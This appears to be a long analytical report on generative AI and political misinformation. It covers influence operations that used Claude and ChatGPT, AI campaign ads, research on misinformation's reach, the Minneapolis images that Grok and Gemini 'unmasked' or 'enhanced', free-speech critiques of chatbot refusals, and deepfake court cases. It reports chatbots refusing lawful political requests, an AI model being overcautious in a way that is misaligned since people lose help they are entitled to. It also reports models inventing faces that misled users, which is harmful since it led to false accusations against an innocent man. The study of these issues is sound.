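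The operation in the Central African Republic was smaller but reached further. Its operator, whom Anthropic linked to a branch of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French stories for Radio Lengo Songo. The station broadcast them daily on FM, and local news outlets carried some of them. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, the highest rating it gave any of the nine. It found that authentic reach was widest where state media distributed the material, so the operators with real audiences had mostly gained them without AI.

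OpenAI's best-known case of the year fits this pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation behind the fake research centre in Latin America Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Antoniuk adds that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by its unwitting local recruits, so the operation's credibility came largely from sincere people. The Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time involved seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

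An earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), helps explain the uneven results. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A campaign can generate any number of posts, but it still has to build an audience, buy one or use someone else's.

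These cases may not be typical. Anthropic often sees an operation while it is still being planned, and it shut some down before they could find an audience, so their low ratings are partly due to its intervention. Clumsy operations are also easier to catch. LKM was exposed when its sites published almost identical articles on the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A more careful operator might never appear in a company's report. But Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, and an ordinary operation may well reach even fewer people. The published ratings cannot show which effect is larger.

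### Whether any of them was a lone believer

The operator in Bangladesh looks most like a sincere partisan. A single person in Gaibandha District used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to send Claude requests for fabricated news in fixed batches. The output included at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Matching videos appeared on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three and found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

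But this operator was not a sincere partisan in the relevant sense, because they did not believe the stories, though they may have believed in the party. They wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Another lone operator, in Kenya, had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and make them look spontaneous. That operator used the same template to advertise shops, which suggests they were a marketer. None of the nine cases involved someone who believed the content and acted alone.

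The threat reports do not show that sincere partisans rarely use Claude to make misleading content. Anthropic defines an influence operation as an effort to manipulate public discourse with "the intent to deceive, distort, or covertly influence". A sincere partisan has no such intent, so she could not have been the tenth case however much she wrote. The reports are good evidence about organised campaigns but provide almost no evidence of how the two problems compare in size.

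### Campaigns that sign their work

Candidates can buy the audience that covert operations struggle to find. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, counted AI-made advertisements during the 2026 midterm campaign, using disclaimers, news reports and its own staff's checks for AI visuals. By May it had found 33, with about $20 million in spending. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the count to 164 in September, with just under $80 million in spending.

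By mid-October the project had counted 220 AI-generated political advertisements, on which advertisers had spent more than $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). It had found less than $50,000 of such spending for the whole 2024 campaign. Republican advertisers paid for 81 per cent of the 220 advertisements and Democrats for 12 per cent. Only 27 per cent carried a disclaimer about AI. The true number of AI-generated advertisements is almost certainly higher, because AI use often leaves no visible sign and only 30 states require disclosure.

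After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited the journalism institute Poynter's total of $187 million, with 90 per cent of the advertisements coming from Republican-affiliated groups. That total is large compared with the scale of any covert operation producing unread articles, but small compared with the more than $10 billion that Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, gives for all campaign advertising.

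The figures measure the use of AI, and many of the advertisements may not have misled anyone. Dale Leal describes a harder case from the Senate race in Texas. Ken Paxton's campaign released a realistic video that appeared to show his opponent, James Talarico, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God was nonbinary. Talarico had made the remarks, but the scene was invented. A notice that AI had generated some of the content appeared 20 seconds in. Some viewers will have taken the video for satire and others for a real recording.

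Advertisements like this one complicate the comparison with sincere partisans. The sponsor has an organisation, a budget and a plan, and anyone can find out who it is. Yet a ban would be hard to defend, because the advertisement is political speech, like Schlapp's post about the pens. Voters may be readier to accept a rule for campaign advertisements than one for ordinary people's posts. Greenwood cites a survey in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to create a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. A rule against such videos might not cover Paxton's, since the words were Talarico's own.

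### When fake and real crowds look alike

If swarms come to imitate grassroots movements perfectly, social media companies will have to choose between removing real people and letting swarms through. Schroeder and colleagues note that opponents could also exploit the confusion by accusing real people of being bots. Sincere crowds would then be a large part of the reason organised campaigns are hard to detect.

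A campaign can also recruit sincere partisans. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this cyborg propaganda. An organiser sends members an instruction through an app, for instance to oppose a tax bill. An AI system turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of one member, and the members post them from their own accounts. The members are real people who may well agree with what they post, but the audience doesn't know that one organiser coordinated the messages. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a commercial platform with confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal, which writes comments for users to post themselves.

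This nearly merges the two problems for the platform that carries the posts. For the AI developer, whether they merge depends on who makes the requests. If the organiser uses a commercial model, the developer can see one customer asking for thousands of versions of one message, much as Anthropic could see the Kenyan batches of 50. If the organiser instead tells members to ask their own chatbots for a post about the tax bill, the developer sees thousands of ordinary requests from people who mean what they say, and it can't distinguish them from requests by people who happen to share an opinion.

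The remedies still differ. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof that an account belongs to a human, ideally without revealing the person's name. They acknowledge that many people lack identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Such checks would make swarms more expensive, but the Arizona woman would pass them. Kunst and colleagues want regulators to treat the organisers behind coordination apps as political action committees, the American groups that must report their political spending. That would expose a hidden organiser but would not affect someone who writes her own posts.

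A swarm also stops when its operator loses access to models and accounts, unless sincere partisans have taken up its story by then.

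## The case that AI adds little to amateur deception, and the evidence against it

Sincere partisans could spread false stories long before they had chatbots. SharpieGate, in 2020, needed little more than phones and a video. Several researchers in communication and computer science argue that generative AI adds very little to this ability. An AI developer who agreed would have little reason to design safeguards around sincere partisans.

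### Supply, demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the year after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that a larger supply of misinformation changes what people consume only if it was scarce before or if people wanted something they couldn't find, and they saw no sign of either. Anyone could already make up a story or put a false caption on an old photograph, and most such posts went unnoticed. People who wanted to read about a stolen election already had plenty to read, and they didn't care much about the details as long as the story supported the right narrative.

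People's limited attention is another constraint. A false post has no effect until somebody sees it. AI makes posts easier to write, but the main difficulty was always reaching an audience, and AI does not give people more time to read.

The three researchers apply similar reasoning to quality. Photoshop had long let people make convincing fakes. The researchers suggest that if producers of misinformation choose not to, it may be because looking more realistic or reliable conflicts with other goals, such as making the material appealing or seemingly authentic. Better tools also help journalists, and people see far more reliable content than misleading content. AI would therefore have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misinformation gained on balance.

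The argument also depends on who sees misleading content. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found that most people see little of it. Around the 2016 US election, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites. Fake news sites made up about 0.1 per cent of their media diet when television is included. The fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62 per cent of the visits to untrustworthy sites. On Twitter, one per cent of users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious sites.

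Budak and colleagues also warn against citing large numbers without a denominator. A deceptively edited video of Joe Biden drew more than 17 million views in 2020. By comparison, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 drew 776 million views in total, which was only 0.04 per cent of what Americans viewed on the platform.

On this account, a voter who asks a chatbot to improve her post about a rigged voting machine gains very little. Most of her readers already agree with her, and better grammar won't change the minds of those who don't. The security expert Bruce Schneier similarly writes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material as social signalling, and that a signal of loyalty does not have to look realistic.

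However, most of the exposure studies count visits or links to websites that researchers have rated as untrustworthy, and have no data on what people see inside the platforms' own apps. Budak and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it can make the estimates too high or too low. These studies would not count a post in which a voter describes her own trouble with a pen, because it doesn't link to such a website. They are good evidence that few people read fake news sites, but much weaker evidence about how often people see an amateur's honest mistake.

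According to the same review, people share false stories in public more than they read them in private. Among links that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, 7.0 per cent of clicks went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5 per cent in representative data. The tweet counts for SharpieGate measure sharing, so they may overstate how widely the rumour was read. Not all researchers accept the reassuring view, however. Scientific American described a vigorous academic debate and cited a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation an even "bigger threat to democracy" than people think.

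### What people did with AI in 2024

Sceptics could check their prediction against the elections of 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's worldwide database of political AI use. They asked whether anyone had intended to deceive in each case and, where someone had, estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

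The study found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. In one of them, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out his typed messages. In the other 39 cases, someone with a few hundred dollars could have hired a photo editor or voice actor and got much the same result. Those cases include the best-known one of the year, a phone message that used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

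A count of known misinformation about the 2024 US election found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by taking material out of context, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that successful misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and need little convincing.

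Simon and Altay (2025) restated the case after those elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They argue that AI misinformation can affect an election only if people produce more of it than of reliable AI content, it reaches voters and holds their attention, and it persuades them. They consider attention the main bottleneck. They concede that a convincing deepfake now takes minutes instead of days, which could weaken the old preference for cheap fakes. They also concede that AI content could have more effect on subjects about which little other information is circulating, although they see no clear reason why it would do better than authentic material even there.

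The figures from 2024 are out of date. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accepted that AI caused no catastrophe that year but wrote that this success "should not be mistaken for stability". Spending on AI-made campaign advertising has since grown greatly. In Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026), a PolitiFact reporter agrees that AI was not the main source of misinformation in 2024, while the elections scholar Thessalia Merivaki says false information is easier to make and spread than it was one or two years ago. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that millions of people now use chatbots both to find election information and to create it.

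Kapoor and Narayanan's definitions pose a problem that newer counts would not solve. They sorted their cases by intent, and sincere partisans rarely intend to deceive. They classed a chatbot's false answer to a genuine question as non-deceptive, though they added that such answers can do harm. A sincere partisan's misleading chart would presumably have been classed the same way. They also limited "misinformation" to outright falsehood, which excludes the kind of misleading framing that turned a true observation about bleeding ink into a story about stolen votes.

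Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, made a similar distinction. They analysed 191 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Nearly nine in ten exploited the tools' normal capabilities, and the rest involved an attack on an AI system itself. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic. The most common goal, in 27 per cent of cases, was to influence public opinion, often with emotional images of war, unrest or urban decay. But they counted only deliberate misuse, which excluded harm from a model's own errors when nobody had set out to exploit it. They also relied on news reports, and acknowledge that journalists pay less attention to cases with less visible harm.

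Even so, some of their findings count against the sceptics. Most of the cases took very little technical skill, and the people involved included private citizens as well as political figures. Marchal and colleagues think that AI has changed the costs and incentives of manipulating information and so drawn in a wider range of people. They also describe uses that are neither plainly malicious nor against the tools' terms of service but still blur the line between authentic and deceptive. Their examples come mainly from campaigning and advocacy. Two activist groups, for instance, recreated the voices of dead victims of school shootings to press Congress for gun control. The activists' cause was sincere, but a listener who came across a clip without knowing how it was made might be misled.

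### Persuasion without deception

Counts like these depend on what reporters notice. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, instead interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan around the presidential election of January 2024 and 37 in India just after that year's general election. The interviewees in Taiwan were defenders, the paper's term for fact-checkers, officials, journalists and others who try to keep political content honest. Those in India also included creators, such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

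The defenders had expected many deepfakes but saw relatively few. To describe what people had made instead, Daepp and colleagues sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promoted or attacked the politician.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes the subject** | "Soft fake": the prime minister's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
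| **Attacks the subject** | "Deep roast": a filter that gives users the face of an angry, scolding candidate | "Deepfake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Only hidden attacks count as deepfakes in this scheme. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and found they could do so without fooling anyone. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made one image of a candidate cartoonish. He said people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real".

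Daepp and colleagues therefore agree with the sceptics that deepfakes were rarer than people had feared, but dispute the explanation. The sceptics point to the cost of reaching an audience and AI's small advantage over older tools, whereas the interviewees talked more about arrest and lost business. One influencer had become careful about facts after an arrest, and the founder of a marketing firm said that clients would drop him if they caught him "doing something shady". Well-funded campaigns could get round the limits on distribution by hiring influencers or paying content farms.

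AI also helped people in campaigns turn text into video, work in languages they didn't speak, and vary the wording of posts. An Indian influencer explained that fact-checkers notice a paid hashtag when every post reads the same, and that captions from ChatGPT avoid this. Daepp and colleagues call such reworded posts AIPasta, after the older practice of copying and pasting one message many times. In Taiwan, a burst of these posts followed a mistranslated government alert that reported a satellite as a missile.

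These advantages go mainly to organised campaigns. The study lists states, political campaigns, troll groups, influencers and content farms as threat actors, but not unpaid believers. It discusses volunteers elsewhere as "participatory" actors, and that evidence counts against the claim that they are the harder group to stop, because the limits built into AI models did constrain them. During a border conflict in India, for example, the AI images in circulation showed cartoon blood at most, which is consistent with the image generators' rules against gore. Technologists told the interviewers that they avoided such limits by running open models on their own machines.

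Social restraints such as fear of a defamation case or a ruined reputation deter people who know they are faking something, but not someone who thinks her picture is accurate. An account with 20 followers also has little reputation to lose. The interviewees were largely experts or elites, so the study cannot show how ordinary users weigh these risks. But the restraints that kept deepfakes rare in India would probably not have stopped the people who made the best-known AI images of January 2026.

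### A face that nobody had photographed

On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old American, as she began to drive away. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos, but within hours pictures that appeared to show him without it were circulating. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, found that X users had uploaded frames from the footage and asked Grok, X's chatbot, to remove the mask, and that it had done so.

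No software can recover what a mask hides, because the video holds no information about it. The model generates a face that fits the visible parts and resembles the faces in its training data. An expert quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) said that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" even when the result looks clear. Versions of the picture differed, and in one the agent was smiling.

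Many people seem to have taken the face for a real one. Lead Stories' *Photos Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Good Shooting Made By Grok* (2026) reproduces a post in which an X user asked, "Has anyone seen this guy?" A Facebook user asked anyone who recognised him to call the Minneapolis police. Each post makes more sense as an honest appeal for witnesses, though a prankster could have written either.

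Others then gave the face a name, Steve Grove. A man with that name owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and resembles the invented face. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Messages flooded his Facebook account, and he told a local newspaper that he has "20 inches of hair", according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good*. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal.

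Another Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, was also accused. IBTimes UK's *AI Misidentification Surge After Renee Good Shooting* reports that a vice president of the newspaper blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". That may be right, since Tuquero could not establish which accounts first shared the pictures. But she describes something closer to a crowd, in which some users publicly asked for a face and others tried to identify it, so the newspaper may have mistaken sincere partisans for an organised campaign.

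Later that month, federal immigration officers in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached them with a handgun, but videos show him holding a phone. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, traced a widely shared picture in which he appears to hold a gun to Gemini, Google's AI model. The picture may have originated when a user asked the model to "enhance" a blurry screenshot. Tony Thomas, a retired general, posted it on X without a caption, so he did not say what he thought it showed.

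Some viewers took the picture as evidence that Pretti was armed when the officers fired. Lead Stories' *Flawed AI-Enhanced Image Of ICE Encounter With Alex Pretti* (2026) compared it with the original footage and found that another agent had already taken his gun by then. People shared the picture widely even though it contains errors that nobody would expect in a photograph. One agent has no head, and a leg merges into a gun on the ground, as Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) points out.

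Senator Dick Durbin used an enhanced frame of the scene, probably the same picture, on the US Senate floor while demanding that the Trump administration answer for the killing, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026). His office later said, in a statement carried by Channels TV, that staff had found it online and "didn't realize until after the fact" that someone had edited it. The cable channel MS NOW made a similar mistake with a portrait of Pretti. It aired a version from the internet that someone had altered with AI, including by broadening his shoulders, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

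### How the sceptical argument fares after Minneapolis

Simon, Altay and Mercier said that new supply matters when people want something they cannot find. After Good's death, many people wanted to see the agent's face, but no photograph of it was available. Simon and Altay later doubted that AI content would outperform authentic material, but in this case there was no authentic picture to compete with. Breaking news often leaves such gaps for a few hours, and a model can fill them at once.

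Kapoor and Narayanan's test of cost also misses that a chatbot lets sincere people fabricate evidence without realising it, and then show it to others in good faith. With older tools, the person who made a fake picture nearly always knew it was fake. A skilled editor could have painted a face onto the agent for a few hundred dollars, but the editor would have known the face was invented, and someone who wanted to identify the agent would have had no reason to pay for it. People asked Grok because they thought it could reveal his real face.

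Simon, Altay and Mercier considered this possibility in 2023 but saw no "clear route" by which a model's mistakes could spread from well-intentioned users and become a serious risk to society. They expected publishers to keep most AI errors out of the news but worried that some would fail to. The Pretti images took a fairly direct route, from anonymous users to a retired general, a senator and a cable channel. Simon and Altay argue that people trust a poor video from the BBC over a polished one from a stranger because they rely on the BBC to check it. That is a good reason to expect most fakes to fail, but it also means that a fake gains a lot of credibility when a trusted institution passes it on unchecked.

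Professionals may also regard enhancement as harmless. The journalist Olivia Reingold posted a photograph of a campaign event that she had "sharpened" with ChatGPT, and saw nothing wrong with it, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. "Sharpened" suggests bringing out detail already in the picture, but a generative model adds plausible-looking detail, and the user cannot tell by looking which parts it added.

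People who check pictures before sharing them can also be misled. In late 2026, pictures that seemed to show Donald Trump kissing his assistant on a golf course spread on several networks. ZeroGPT, one of the first detectors that Google suggests, rated them "93% real". Novak (2026) reports in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* that a more reliable tool found an invisible mark from OpenAI's software. The maker's motives are unknown, but anyone who checked the pictures with ZeroGPT would have become more confident that they were real. An old photograph with a false caption is easier to expose, since a search can often turn up the original.

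Some of the sceptics' points remain strong. Nobody has shown that the Minneapolis images changed public opinion about the shootings, and the people who believed them probably already disliked the agents or distrusted Pretti. Before the picture appeared, officials had said that Pretti was armed. PolitiFact published its correction about the unmasked agent within a day, and by then several news outlets had named someone else. Fact-checkers also chose these few cases because the images had spread, so the cases don't show how often such requests produce nothing that spreads.

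Yet sceptical researchers have mostly studied whether AI changes votes or opinions on a large scale. A small audience that is already convinced can still harm one person. Steve Grove of Springfield lost his Facebook account and had to deny killing someone, and this would have happened even if all his accusers had hated immigration agents for years. Budak and colleagues identify such audiences as the main consumers of false content, and recommend concentrating on them because the risk of real-world harm is greatest there.

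### Better arguments and the same audience

AI could also help an amateur by making her case more persuasive. Simon and Altay doubt this would help her much, because even professionals persuade very few voters. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which estimated an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine further experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters produced only small differences in turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates.

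Conversations with a chatbot may persuade better than advertisements, since a model can answer each objection as it comes up. Simon and Altay accept that models can pick out facts to support a dubious position. But they note that people were paid to take part in the experiments, and might not hold such conversations otherwise, or might dismiss a chatbot they consider biased. The experiments also differ from how an amateur uses AI. The voter with the touchscreen story asks a model for a better paragraph, which her followers may scroll past, rather than sending them to argue with the model for ten minutes.

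Better writing does not bring an amateur partisan more followers either. OpenAI found that the number of people who saw a campaign's AI-generated posts depended largely on how popular the accounts were, and the same is presumably true of her posts. But AI may improve her chance of trading up, which means getting an influencer to repeat her claim. An influencer looking for evidence of fraud has more use for a clear explanation with a chart than for a muddled complaint. Experiments that measure changes in readers' opinions do not capture this effect, because the reader who matters most is one influencer who already agrees with her.

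The number of similar posts may matter more than the quality of each one. Daepp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were significantly more likely to see a real consensus behind AI-reworded messages (AIPasta) than behind copied and pasted ones. The technique was meant for campaigns, but sincere partisans could produce the same effect without planning to. If hundreds of them each ask a chatbot to reword the same rumour, readers will see hundreds of different posts from real people. Readers will be right about how many people believe the rumour, but they may wrongly assume that each of those people saw something for themselves.

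## The case that sincere partisan content is not misuse at all

When hundreds of people ask a chatbot to reword the same rumour, each of them is using it to say what they think. Defenders of free expression see nothing in this that a company should prevent. In their view, people have a right to argue, exaggerate, mock the powerful and be wrong, and they keep that right when a chatbot helps with the wording. By this reasoning, an operator who invents 1,000 voters is misusing the chatbot, but a real voter who has drawn the wrong conclusion from a faulty touchscreen is not.

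The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, applies this view to AI companies. It measures their rules against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Under Article 19, a restriction on expression must be set out in a clear public rule, serve a recognised aim, such as protecting public order or other people's reputations, and be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. These tests also apply to disinformation. The committee that interprets the treaty has ruled out general bans on erroneous opinions, and UN guidance protects even the "erroneous interpretation of facts or events". SharpieGate fits that description closely, since the ink did bleed through and people mistakenly took this to mean that votes were being stolen.

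The view also rests on a worry about the power of AI companies. Hundreds of millions of people use a handful of chatbots to find information and to write. A company that decides which sincere claims its chatbot will help with gives some citizens skilled writing help and denies it to their opponents, though the opponents can still make their claims without it. The think tank fears that such choices will entrench "orthodoxies", or unstated limits on acceptable debate.

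### What tests of the chatbots found

The project's first review, in 2024, found that chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of its prompts. They often argued one side of a question but not the other, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, though the evidence for that bias was anecdotal. For the 2025 review, researchers sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. All but Alibaba's answered at least 73 per cent, and those from xAI, Google and Meta answered more than 90 per cent. The companies' rules on disinformation remained vague.

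Seven of the eight models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post, which is what sincere partisans mostly want. The think tank accepts that a chatbot asked whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory should give the most reliable information it can. But if a user asks for a post arguing that it did, the think tank believes the company should refuse only if the refusal would pass the tests in Article 19. It would rather the model engage with the request and add relevant information.

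The review covered only text and scored openness rather than accuracy, and companies have released newer models since. xAI's Grok 4 came first, with 65 per cent of the possible points, and three months later Grok generated a fictitious face for the immigration agent in Minneapolis.

More recent evidence of uneven treatment comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent* points out that the board sent all its queries from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The board warned that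 models may be spreading the speech norms of repressive governments.

This supports the worry about power, because an Australian who wants to criticise a foreign ruler gets less help than one who wants to criticise their own king. It does not show that companies treat the American left and right differently, or that refusing to help with misleading claims leads to refusing criticism. Free-speech advocates also do not want governments to correct the companies. In July 2026 the think tank told the US Federal Trade Commission that the commission's proposed policy on the "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment, which bars laws abridging free speech (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026, *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*).

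### Voting by text message

American law seldom punishes a political falsehood merely for being false. Prosecutors and plaintiffs usually have to prove something more, such as an agreement with others, knowledge that the statement was false, or an injury.

The Second Circuit decided *United States v. Mackey* (2025) on the question of whether Douglass Mackey had entered into an agreement with others. Mackey posted on Twitter as "Ricky Vaughn" and had 51,000 followers by September 2016. A week before that year's presidential election, he posted two memes and reposted a third, falsely telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. Prosecutors charged him under a law that makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to injure anyone in the exercise of a constitutional right. The jury first reported that it could not agree, then convicted him in 2023, and the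 judge sentenced him to seven months in prison.

Posting the memes alone would not have broken this law, even if Mackey wanted to stop people from voting. Prosecutors had to prove that he had joined an agreement, and they relied on a private Twitter group called the War Room, where members had discussed how to make similar memes believable. Mackey was a member but had posted nothing there for two weeks. The group received more than 600 messages a day, and only 12 of the messages in evidence concerned the scheme. Prosecutors could not show that he had seen any of those 12. He had downloaded his two memes from 4chan, a public message board. In July 2025 the appeal court reversed the conviction and ordered an acquittal, because no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that he had joined an agreement. The judges did not decide whether the law covers a scheme like this.

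The court also considered that other people might have shared the memes as satire, or because they had been "genuinely tricked" and wanted to spread the word. The second group would be sincere partisans, presumably Clinton supporters trying to help their candidate. Since a repost looks the same whatever the reason for it, the court refused to infer a conspiracy from one.

Mackey was not sincere in this sense. He testified that he thought anyone would know you can't vote from home, and that he had wanted to annoy the media and the Clinton campaign. The ruling therefore means that this charge can't be used against someone who acts alone, whether they are lying or believe what they post. A safeguard that looks for coordination has much the same limit.

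### Parody and the Kohls cases

Other laws are meant to apply to individuals directly. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a video that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to have her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state legislator, shared Musk's post. Kohls sued California over two new laws, and he and Franson sued Minnesota over another.

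One of the Californian laws, AB 2839, covered realistic fake audio and video of candidates that was likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered altered images of voting machines and ballots that were likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such material could sue. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law.

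Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But under the First Amendment, a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available. California's law punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not ones that helped a candidate, and the state had not shown that fact-checking or its existing laws would fail. The law allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which could fill the whole screen and, in the judge's words, "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague.

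A second law, AB 2655, put duties on large platforms instead of their users. A judge struck it down in the same litigation (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California appealed in September 2025. Kohls's side defends the AB 2655 ruling in a March 2026 brief, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by his lawyers.

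The Minnesota case has gone worse for Kohls. The state's law bans sharing a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person depicted, if the sharer intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the ruling. Kohls could not challenge the law because his labelled parodies are not deepfakes under it. Franson could, because she had shared the video without a label, but she had waited 16 months to sue. The judges did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

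They later refused to rehear the case, which was then on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by X, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*. In December 2025, a judge denied X an early ruling because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*).

Minnesota's law applies to anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake. A partisan who believed the Harris video was real and shared it to sway voters could therefore break the law if she should have recognised it as fake. Few other rules in this field make careless believers liable as well as liars.

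Courts have been skeptical of laws that single out political attacks. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's election deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The law requires disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, and the judge found it probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026).

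### Who decides what a speaker knew

Senators from both parties introduced the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) in March 2025. According to a summary by The Lobby News, the bill would generally ban people from "knowingly" distributing materially deceptive AI-made audio or video of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money. On a natural reading, it would not cover someone who believes the recording is real. The bill went to a committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists no progress after that. Shapanka noted in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections in September 2026.

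A knowledge requirement protects sincere people only if officials accept that they are sincere. Another Minnesota case shows why free-speech advocates doubt that officials will. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, a group that campaigns on election integrity, believes that the state constitution bars people convicted of serious crimes from voting until they finish their sentence, including supervised release. A state statute lets them vote once they leave prison. Another statute bans knowingly false statements intended to stop others from voting. When the group sued to protect its right to state its view, a county counterclaimed for damages and an order restraining the group. The state and the county argued that who may vote is a settled fact, so false statements about it have no protection.

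The Eighth Circuit disagreed in August 2026 and ordered a preliminary injunction. Judge Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote that each side based its opinion on a real legal text, and that the government could not endorse one opinion and criminalise the other. The First Amendment protected the group's statements whether or not they were correct. He also noted that the law punished discouraging eligible voters but not encouraging ineligible ones. Under the law, the group could advertise that 16-year-olds can vote, but not that people still serving a sentence cannot.

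An AI developer is less able than any of these officials to judge what a person knows. The prosecutors in Mackey's case had his private messages and a cooperating witness, and after a five-day trial they still could not prove what he had read. A developer often has only one conversation, so if it refuses only those users it thinks are lying, it will have to guess. Its guesses will probably depend on which political claims its staff think a reasonable person could believe.

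### Replies from the other side

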